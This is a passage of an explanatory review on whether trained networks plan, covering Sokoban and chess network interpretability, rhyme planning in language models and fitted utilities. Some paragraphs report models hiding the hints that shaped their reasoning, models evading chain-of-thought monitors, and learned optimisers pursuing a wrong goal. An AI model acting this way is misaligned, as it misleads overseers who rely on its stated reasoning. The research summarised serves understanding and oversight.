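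In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the network's own arrows soon ran along the long route, although the researchers had changed only its first square. A purely reactive network would not be expected to redraw the rest. The detour alone is weaker evidence of planning, because the researchers kept adding the "never" patterns at every step, so a network that simply avoided squares with that mark, and otherwise reacted to its surroundings, might also have taken the long route.

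### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another network of the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. They inspected each channel and found 59 "path channels": 20 for the movement of boxes, 10 for the movement of the player, and 29 that combine several directions. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right.

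To test these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and recalculated those channels from a single view of the board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37. Because the path group is larger, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

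Taufeeque and colleagues could also change the network's next move by editing the channels. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when using probes. Editing the player's channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% when using probes. The researchers think probes do worse because they give some weight to channels that vary with the route but don't affect it.

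The weights between the channels show how the network constructs a route. Suppose a box is at the left end of a row of six free squares and its target is at the right end. The box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 5. In simplified form, the network starts by marking square 1, where the box is, and square 5, next to the target. Other weights copy each mark to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The first extension marks squares 2 and 4, and the second marks square 3, which completes the route. Working only forwards from the box would take four extensions.

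The weights that turn a route round a corner are weaker than those that extend it straight, so the network usually turns only when it can't go straight on. At a wall, the channel takes a negative value. The weights that extend a route also carry this value back along it, which erases the last few squares and lets another route grow. If two routes for one box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one route is left.

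In one test level, a route ran into a wall and shrank back, and the network found another way from an earlier junction. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the route didn't shrink, and the network tried to connect the box to its target straight through the wall. The researchers repeated this change in cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a route had shrunk next to a negative number. The change prevented the shrinking 85.1% of the time in channels for the more distant future, but only 48.9% of the time in channels for roughly the next ten steps, where negative numbers also have other uses.

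The researchers used their understanding of how the network worked to make it solve a much larger level. It had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, counting the outer wall, and failed a 40 by 40 level because the marks faded before the two ends of the route met. It could solve the level once the researchers strengthened the weights that maintain and update the channels. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. The network's usual output stage only fits the original board size, so on large boards the researchers used a small probe to read the next move from the network's activity. A network that had only memorised responses to small boards couldn't have been improved this way, though success on a few hand-built levels doesn't show that this one can solve large puzzles in general.

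Four more networks that started from different random weights developed similar channels and connections. The account is incomplete because Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 of the channels and can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move another. The network also sometimes changes its route when the researchers move the player by one square, even if the best route stays the same.

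### Whether the network compares values

The network learned by an actor-critic method, so it has a critic that estimates future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels also resemble estimates of how good each action is, because targets raise the numbers, obstacles lower them, and the network generally chooses the direction with the highest number.

But these numbers don't measure reward. The network loses 0.1 points with every step, so an accurate estimate would be lower for a longer route. In one experiment, the network received two partly drawn routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. It completed both and took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter one.

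The network normally takes short routes without comparing lengths, because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. The numbers in the path channels therefore seem closer to the tendencies of the rat with two levers than to value estimates. Training used estimates of long-term reward, and the network's critic still produces them. But as far as anyone has traced how the network chooses a route, it doesn't compare these estimates, even though it may be dozens of moves from finishing the level.

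### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues had already found evidence of look-ahead in the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines its network with a tree search. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), they switched off the search and studied the network alone, which proposes a move after a single pass through its 15 layers. Unlike the Sokoban network, it had learned by imitating the results of searches, so its training data came from a program that planned with an explicit model.

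In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides. If the network looks ahead, it should have some information about h4 before it moves the knight. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, because simple pattern recognition was less likely to be enough for these.

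The researchers then changed each board slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the right move looked much worse to the network. They copied the network's activity for one square from the changed board into its calculation for the original board. If this made the right move much less likely, the square had held important information. In a middle layer, copying the activity for the third move's destination square had an average effect equivalent to lowering the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square changed on the board, would have lowered it only to about 37%.

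Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. When they cut only this one connection, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Cutting the component's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could identify the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

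They called this look-ahead rather than search because they followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed the lines further and found traces of the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh, which are the player's own third and fourth moves.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as we would expect if it compared the two lines. But the results varied a lot by puzzle type. In some types, no single component of the kind identified by Jenner and colleagues had much effect. Cruz concludes that we can't tell from the experiments whether this is true planning or sophisticated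 pattern matching.

### Solutions that the chess network overrides

A network can also look ahead, find the right move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first after an earlier layer but not in the final answer. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected by the same rules. Almost half of the 8,648 puzzles ended in checkmate.

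Repeating the earlier tests on these puzzles showed that look-ahead was still working. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. But 87.3% of the correct lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its last layers seem to add a general bias towards safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

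To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activity in a late layer so that reducing the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice of move. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This result is a little ambiguous, because bold moves are usually right in puzzles, so a push towards boldness might help even without look-ahead. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same shift solved about a third of those it hadn't got right at any layer, but failed 129 that it had solved before.

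Sandmann and colleagues found more direct evidence that the lost moves came from look-ahead by cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found. They used puzzles where look-ahead was detectable and the right move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. In 29.9% of these puzzles, cutting that connection alone removed the right move from first place.

The network also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. When the researchers gave it the positions after the right move and after the move the network had chosen, it rated the first more highly in 97.0% of the puzzles. The network could therefore produce good value estimates, but it didn't choose its move by trying each one and comparing the resulting positions. The full program does compare positions this way during its search, and with enough search it finds the right moves.

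Finding a look-ahead mechanism inside a network isn't enough to predict how the network will play. Someone who had found this mechanism might have expected the network to play these checkmates, though its wrong moves alone might have suggested that it couldn't look ahead.

### Planning or an elaborate heuristic

Neither network meets the strict definition of planning, which requires an explicit model. Some of the Sokoban network's weights encode where a box goes when the player pushes it, and Taufeeque and colleagues call them part of a learned transition model. But nobody can use those weights to compute the next board from a given board and move.

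The Sokoban network meets most of the functional definition, since it forms routes before following them, and changing the routes changes its behaviour. The main doubt is whether it meets the remaining part of the definition, evaluation. As evidence that it does, Bush and colleagues offer mostly examples of routes that improve. Taufeeque and colleagues add a mechanism by which a route that runs into a wall gets a negative number and shrinks.

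A sceptic could say that this is just a heuristic for tracing paths. Each step applies a local rule, such as "copy the mark to the next square unless there is a wall". The network may never represent a complete future board, and its rules suit a game in which a square's next state depends mostly on the squares around it. The network also selects whichever route is completed first, which is a crude way to judge routes.

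The local rules don't seem a good reason to deny that the network plans, because ordinary search programs also consist of simple steps. Whether a system plans depends on what its steps do together. The Sokoban network marks moves it hasn't made, follows them to a target or an obstacle, and drops routes that fail. The rule rat at the fork does nothing like this between seeing its situation and acting. Bush and colleagues also found that the network could redraw its routes when walls appeared or disappeared mid-level, and could plan for levels with extra boxes, though it had met neither situation in training. A stored set of responses would be unlikely to cope with so many new situations.

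On balance, the Sokoban network plans in the functional sense, though it mostly evaluates whether a route works and much less how good it is. Planning in classical AI requires no more than that. But the wall mechanism doesn't obviously explain the blocked corridor case, because the box itself had a clear path there. The network must have some other way of detecting that the player would get stuck, perhaps a learned rule for recognising dangerous positions.

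The case for planning in the chess network is weaker. Information about future moves clearly affects its choice, and Cruz found signs that it compares alternatives, but these studies don't show it trying a line, predicting a bad result and changing the line. It also uses heuristics alongside look-ahead, and in the overridden puzzles the heuristics determine its move. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and it may make most of its moves in ordinary games by recognising patterns.

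### Networks with weaker signs of planning

Bush and colleagues also examined networks of other designs, including one with a single layer that ran nine times before each move. It solved 84.9% of new levels, but waiting five steps helped it solve only 0.8% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Probes found routes in this network, and the researchers could use them to steer it, although its behaviour alone would have made it a poor candidate for planning.

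A network with 24 blocks and no memory between steps gave mixed results. In only two of the four levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate had it formed a complete set of working routes by its tenth layer. Changing the network's activity to alter its behaviour worked very well in the first layer, although probes read the routes more accurately in later ones. The researchers can only guess that this mismatch arises because the network makes a first plan early and then refines it.

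Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found in 2025 that networks can do arithmetic with a large collection of heuristics instead of a general method. Many game-playing networks could also rely on heuristics in this way. Researchers chose the Sokoban network because it already behaved as if it planned, and chose chess puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely. Their results therefore show that training can produce internal planning, but not how often it does.

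The design of the Sokoban network may also have helped it learn to plan. It keeps a grid in the shape of the board and passes information between neighbouring squares, which suits a game about pushing boxes from square to square. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but that game also takes place on a grid. They leave open whether an ordinary network could learn to plan in an environment that doesn't match its structure so closely.

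## Evidence from language models

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of human writing, then usually train it further by rewarding good answers. Neither stage builds in a planner or a utility function, so the model could be a purely reactive policy. But people planned much of the writing it learned from, and it can write out a plan before it acts. Researchers can therefore look for planning in the network's internal activity and in the text it writes.

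### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of internal planning, because the second line of a couplet must rhyme with the first. A model could write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and find a rhyming word at the end, or it could pick the last word first and write a line that leads up to it.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a second network to break Haiku's activity down into millions of features, each ideally responding to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit".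 The words before the ending changed too, since "like a starving" wouldn't suit a habit.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes two further tests from that study. In one, the researchers suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In the other, they added a feature for a chosen word in 25 randomly selected poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed the rest or the model doesn't always plan.

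This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes settles on an ending and writes towards it, as a classical AI planner works towards a goal. The evidence for planning in the functional sense is incomplete, because nobody showed the model forming several possible lines and rejecting those that would turn out badly. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, but the model may just have used whichever was stronger.

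### The same test on other models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Its features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

The same model sometimes planned when it wrote computer programs. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which has index 1 in the programming language. Features for that "1" were already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. On other programming tasks it improvised, and it could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

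Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that for a model to plan a word, an internal representation of that word must cause the model both to write it later and to write earlier words that prepare for it. They looked for both effects in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of a couplet's first line, they weakened the features for its rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did. In most couplets, the rhyme had little influence on how the models began the second line, and they referred back to the first line only near the end of the second.

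Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a first line. One model originally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight" rhymes, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

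To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that word again. All 23 models chose the right rhyme more often than chance.

The two studies may disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a weaker influence from the preceding words. In Maar and colleagues' test, only those words could guide the choice. Their result shows that the words favour the rhyme, but not that the model had already chosen an ending. The model may instead have learned that phrases like "bathed in a golden" are common in poems with that rhyme.

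### Information that a model doesn't use

A model doesn't need to carry a plan forward to rhyme, because the first line stays in its input and it can still access the rhyming word. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested which models do carry a plan forward. They copied a model's activity from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another, either at the rhyming word or at the line break. The table gives the share of completed lines that switched to the first poem's rhyme when they copied every layer.

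| Model | Copied at the rhyming word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on information at the line break to produce the rhyme. In that model, five of the components that move information between tokens accounted for nearly all of the effect. Probes could also predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but those models used the earlier rhyming word instead. Each figure comes from only five pairs of poems, though a separate method found the same pattern for the largest model in each family.

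Jacopin looked for a plan at the line break in four even smaller models and found none. Copying all the activity there from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. When Jacopin strengthened a word at the line break, the model nearly always wrote that word at the start of the next line, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies rather than a refutation of it, because the models were far smaller than Haiku and the tools for finding features were much cruder.

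These experiments have mostly used verse because rhymes are easy to find inside a network. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that a search for similar features for programming and cooking found none distinct enough to use. The models might still plan in those areas in a way this method can't detect.

### How far ahead models look

The clearest planning in Hanna and Ameisen's study extends one word ahead. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", which is more common in English, while the largest was right in more than 80% of the cases that needed "an". Suppressing the largest model's features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In models that had got such sentences wrong, strengthening the equivalent features made "an" more likely. Neither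 change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

Hanna and Ameisen point out that models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number they have to work out. Since "is 1" is hardly a fixed phrase, they use this to answer the possible objection that a model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, and so plans nothing. Still, this is planning on a very small scale. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise reports that, when Llama and Qwen models generated random samples, their activity contained much less information about tokens further ahead.

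The way models learn may explain this. Suppose five roads lead out of a town, each through its own chain of villages. A model gets a list of the links between villages and a destination, and must write out the route. Only the first village requires it to look ahead, because after that it can copy the next link from the list. During training, the model always sees the correct route so far, so this shortcut gets nearly every token right but does little to help it learn the first step. It therefore guesses the first road and is right one time in five. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a puzzle of this kind and notes that models trained only to predict the next token struggle with it.

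Predicting tokens may still teach a model to plan. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found computation that served later tokens in models trained on tasks that demand foresight, and the pattern resembled working backwards from the goal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when they learn from rewards for their own output, because they must then continue from any bad first step they make.

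### Skills made of narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues found that networks can do arithmetic with a large collection of heuristics, which fits what Anthropic's researchers saw when Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another used something like a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school.

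The rules are narrow, but they can apply to more than one kind of question. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add a duration to a starting time. A collection of heuristics can therefore handle many new cases.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the turns that taxis took through New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist. When the models were forced to take detours, they did much worse. This is close to a revaluation test in which the route changes, and it suggests that the models had learned which turns usually follow which, but not a consistent map.

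In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues found the same gap in physics. A model that predicted the orbits of planets well didn't apply Newton's laws when they adapted it to predict forces. Success on such tests wouldn't prove that a model has a map, as Li and colleagues' tic-tac-toe program shows, but a model that fails on detours evidently can't rely on an accurate map, whatever its internals contain.

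### Plans in writing

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to hold a plan in its internal activity, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. It can list actions, predict the result of each and choose between them over many steps, even if it never does all of this within a single step. When the written reasoning does this and guides the action, the model plans in the functional sense. If the model can also say what an action would lead to when asked separately, it arguably comes close to meeting the strict definition too.

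In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) built such a system to design molecules. The model writes down its predictions for five properties of a molecule before a separate program scores the molecule, and training rewards both good molecules and accurate predictions. Within a limit of 3,000 molecules, its best ones scored 4.39 on average, compared with 4.21 for the best of six other methods. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The other methods also differed from it in more than the predictions, so the comparison doesn't show that writing predictions caused the higher score.

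A written plan might also be a justification for something the model would have done anyway. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning supporting those answers without mentioning the nudge. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that newer models, trained to reason at length, still do this. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint about the answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Maar and colleagues take such cases as evidence of internal planning, because the model must be considering the answer before it writes the reasoning. But a hint could also bias each step a little without the model settling on an answer at the start.

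A model's written reasoning can affect its answer even if it leaves out something else that affected it. We can test this more directly by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answers changed often on some tasks and rarely on others. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues made the hidden part of a task hard enough that a model couldn't do it without writing out the steps, and the steps then appeared in the text.

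Written plans therefore seem most likely to cause a model's actions when the problem is too hard to solve without writing out the reasoning. On easy problems, the plan may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This shows that language models can pursue a goal through many steps, but not whether they do so by planning, by following learned rules or by a mixture of the two.

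### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have coherent preferences. They repeatedly showed a model two outcomes, such as receiving some money or a change in the world, and asked which it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders.

A model's answers can vary, so they gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

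*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose the square root is 1 for every pair. If a model picks A over B 84% of the time, A's average utility must be 1 higher than B's, because Φ(1) is 0.84. If it also picks B over C 84% of the time, A is 2 above C, and it should pick A over C 98% of the time. If it picks A only half the time, no set of averages fits all three results.

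The fit was better for more capable models, and circular preferences became rare in the largest ones. The utilities fitted to lotteries were also close to the expected utilities of their outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. Probes predicted an outcome's fitted utility from the model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two options, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

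Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how a question was presented could greatly change the values that models expressed. Mazeika and colleagues had tested different wordings and languages, and report that the fitted utilities stayed similar. But their method can hide some instability. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders makes it appear to value the two outcomes equally, although it has no preference between them.

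Even a very good fit shows only that the model chooses as if it used the fitted utilities. The probes also show that the network contains information about those utilities, but the largest Qwen and Llama models had information about the rhyme at the line break and didn't use it there. To show that the numbers drive a model's choices, researchers would have to change them inside the network and check that the choices shift as the formula predicts. Even then, the numbers could be either estimates of how good each outcome is or only tendencies to choose it, like those of the rat with two levers.

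## Comparisons of agents with and without search or value estimates

Some people argue that a very capable agent must be an explicit maximiser, meaning that it represents a goal and searches for the actions that best achieve it. Ten yes-or-no facts about a maze make 1,024 combinations, and thirty make about 1.07 billion, far too many for an agent to learn a separate rule for each. They conclude that if the agent still acts well in cases it has never met, it must be deriving its actions from its goals.

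There are too many cases for a table with one entry each, but an agent could still use heuristics. A rule that applies whenever three of the thirty features have particular values covers 2²⁷, or about 134 million, cases. An agent could also give each feature a weight and act if the weights of the features present add up to enough. That takes about thirty numbers for all billion cases. Such rules do badly when one feature changes the importance of others. In chess, for example, moving a single pawn can turn a good sacrifice into a blunder. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that no manageable set of rules works well enough in the environments that matter.

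### Reasons to expect search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap, searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water.

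Training is also a search through possible networks for one that performs well. The work of finding good actions can therefore happen during training, when the agent acts, or both. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the more varied the environment, the greater the benefit of doing this work when the agent acts.

They measure the work in bits. Each bit halves the number of options left, so picking the best of 1,024 plans takes 10 bits. Suppose training can supply *P* bits in total, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing an agent that can supply *x* bits of its own in each situation uses up *f*(*x*) of the training bits. Training divides the rest among the *N* situations, so each one gets

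(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and it takes 500 bits to produce an agent that can do 10 bits of search. With 10 kinds of situation, an agent without search gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits for each, and an agent with search gets (1,000 - 500) / 10 + 10 = 60. With 100 kinds, the agent without search gets 10 bits for each and the agent with search gets 15. The agent with search gets more whenever there are more than 50 kinds of situation.

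Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as a toy model. It assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which favours search because heuristics are most useful when they carry over between situations.

Search can also be the simpler solution. A program that can find the way through any maze can be shorter than the list of turns through one long maze. If training favours simple solutions, it might produce the search program even if the agent sees only one maze. But search takes longer to run, and Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics that training has worked out in advance. Training also changes a network in small steps, so it may never produce a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place.

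The essay *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* makes a different argument, based on adaptability. Suppose an agent can enter any unfamiliar environment, work out its rules and do well there. Nobody could have given it the right heuristics in advance, so it has to produce them itself. To know which heuristics to keep, it must judge how well it is doing, and whatever standard it uses is its utility function.

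The essay illustrates how planning might develop in an agent that plays platform games. At first the agent has fixed reactions, such as jumping when something flies towards it. If the height of its jump varies between levels, it can measure the height and adjust its reactions in a standard way. But on some levels, jumping might also fire a shot, and there may be too many combinations like this to memorise. The agent then has to experiment and judge the results. Experiments can be fatal, so it does better to imagine the results first, which requires a model. Once it can plan, it reaches unfamiliar places where its old reactions are of little use, and planning gradually replaces them.

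The story is plausible, though its author calls it highly speculative. Its weakest step is the move from judging how well things are going to having a utility function. The rat that learns by policy gradient responds to the pellets it gets but never estimates how good either lever is. An agent might also use different standards in different environments. No real agent has to cope with every possible environment, and adapting within a limited range may not require search. The recurrent network trained on the two-step task, for example, may have solved it with a fixed rule.

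### Steering without search

An agent can reliably reach an outcome without searching for a way to do it. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature as the weather changes, without comparing options. Even without tree search, the policy network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo steers games towards a win against people trying to stop it. A large enough collection of heuristics might therefore be as effective as a search.

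A common worry about explicit maximisers is that training might give them the wrong goal, which they would then pursue skilfully. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to red things instead, and if so, it will expertly find its way to some other red object when the doors are blue. An agent made of heuristics could make the same mistake.

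Some people think that humans and trained networks consist largely of heuristics, each of which becomes active in circumstances like those in which it led to reward. They expect such agents to differ from maximisers mainly in extreme cases. Suppose two shopkeepers make equal profits, one by maximising profit and the other by following rules such as "serve people quickly" and "keep costs down". If a bizarre but very profitable scheme becomes possible, the maximiser will adopt it, but the shopkeeper following the rules may not even consider it.

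An agent can also use heuristics when they work and reason explicitly when they don't. Strong chess players seem to do this by saving their thinking time for positions where deeper search would improve the move.

If capable agents have to search, an agent should lose most of its ability when researchers remove its search, at least on unfamiliar problems, but it should lose little if heuristics are enough.

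### Chess networks that learned from a search

Amortised planning means training a network to immediately give the answers a search would produce. The search takes a lot of computation, but it only has to run during training. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move. Calculating them all on a single computer would have taken about 24 years.

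They trained three kinds of network on this material:

- An action-value network receives a position and a move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. It does this for every legal move, and a simple program plays the one with the highest estimate.
- A position-value network receives only a position. The program uses the rules of chess to work out the position after each legal move, and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
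- A move-copying network predicts Stockfish's favourite move directly.

With an action-value network, the program compares value estimates for moves without predicting any positions. With a position-value network, it uses an exact model to look one move ahead. With a move-copying network, it needs neither a model nor value estimates to choose a move.

Ruoss and colleagues compared their largest action-value network with Stockfish and with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learned by playing against themselves. They tested both self-taught programs with tree search, with only the value network, and with only the network that suggests moves. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

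| Player | Search when playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest action-value network | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move network | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | one move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, complete | tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | one move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
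| Leela, complete | tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | tree search | 2711 | 99.8% |

The action-value network also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Most of the positions it faced were new to it. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have been looking up memorised answers. A network can evidently handle many new positions without a programmed search.

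But search still helps a great deal in chess. The network is 412 points below the version of Stockfish it learned from, so it should score only about 9% against that version. Comparing the same program with and without search is more informative, because the networks are the same. Tree search raised Leela's rating by 440 points over its value network alone and AlphaZero's by 478.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally to play chess well. Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks' play but didn't examine how the networks computed their answers, so the networks may look ahead internally, as researchers found Leela's network does. Among smaller networks with the same number of parameters, those with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and those with 16 layers solved 81.3%, but going from 16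 layers to 32 brought no improvement. More layers allow more steps of calculation, which can help heuristics as well as look-ahead.

The action-value network had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data assigned a 100% chance of winning to both a checkmate in three moves and one in five, so training did not favour the quicker one. The network also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either, and sometimes drew or even lost. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves if all five had an estimated chance of winning above 99%. The network's Lichess results therefore include some help from search.

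An accurate estimate of the chance of winning is therefore not enough to guide an agent to a distant goal if the estimate is the same for every move. A small penalty for delay would help. If each move reduced the value of a win by 1%, mate in three would be worth 0.97 and mate in five 0.95, and the network could select the faster mate without any search.

### Copying values or copying moves

Ruoss and colleagues also compared small versions of the three kinds of network. They first trained all three on the same million games. Those games contain about 1.6 billion legal moves but only 55 million positions, so the action-value network had about thirty times as many examples as the other two. They then repeated the comparison with 40 million examples for each network.

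| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved, same games | Rating above move-copying, same games | Rating above move-copying, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's favourite move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

With equal amounts of data, the two kinds of value network were about equally strong, so working out the exact next position gave no clear advantage over judging the move directly. Both were about 250 points better than the move-copying network, so they should score roughly 81% against it.

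This could mean that comparing values helps when choosing a move, or it may be that value networks learn more from each example. Suppose Stockfish gives one move a 60% chance of winning, another 59%, and all the others less than 20%. The move-copying network learns only that the first is best, so its training treats the second as no better than the worst. Ruoss and colleagues favour this explanation and suspect that most of the gap would disappear if the move-copying network learned from Stockfish's assessment of all the moves, though they didn't test this.

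Leela's move network supports them to some extent. It chooses moves without comparing values, and its rating of 2292 is almost the same as the largest action-value network's. However, it learned by a different method and receives the game's history as well as the current position.

### Shuffled pieces and extra knights

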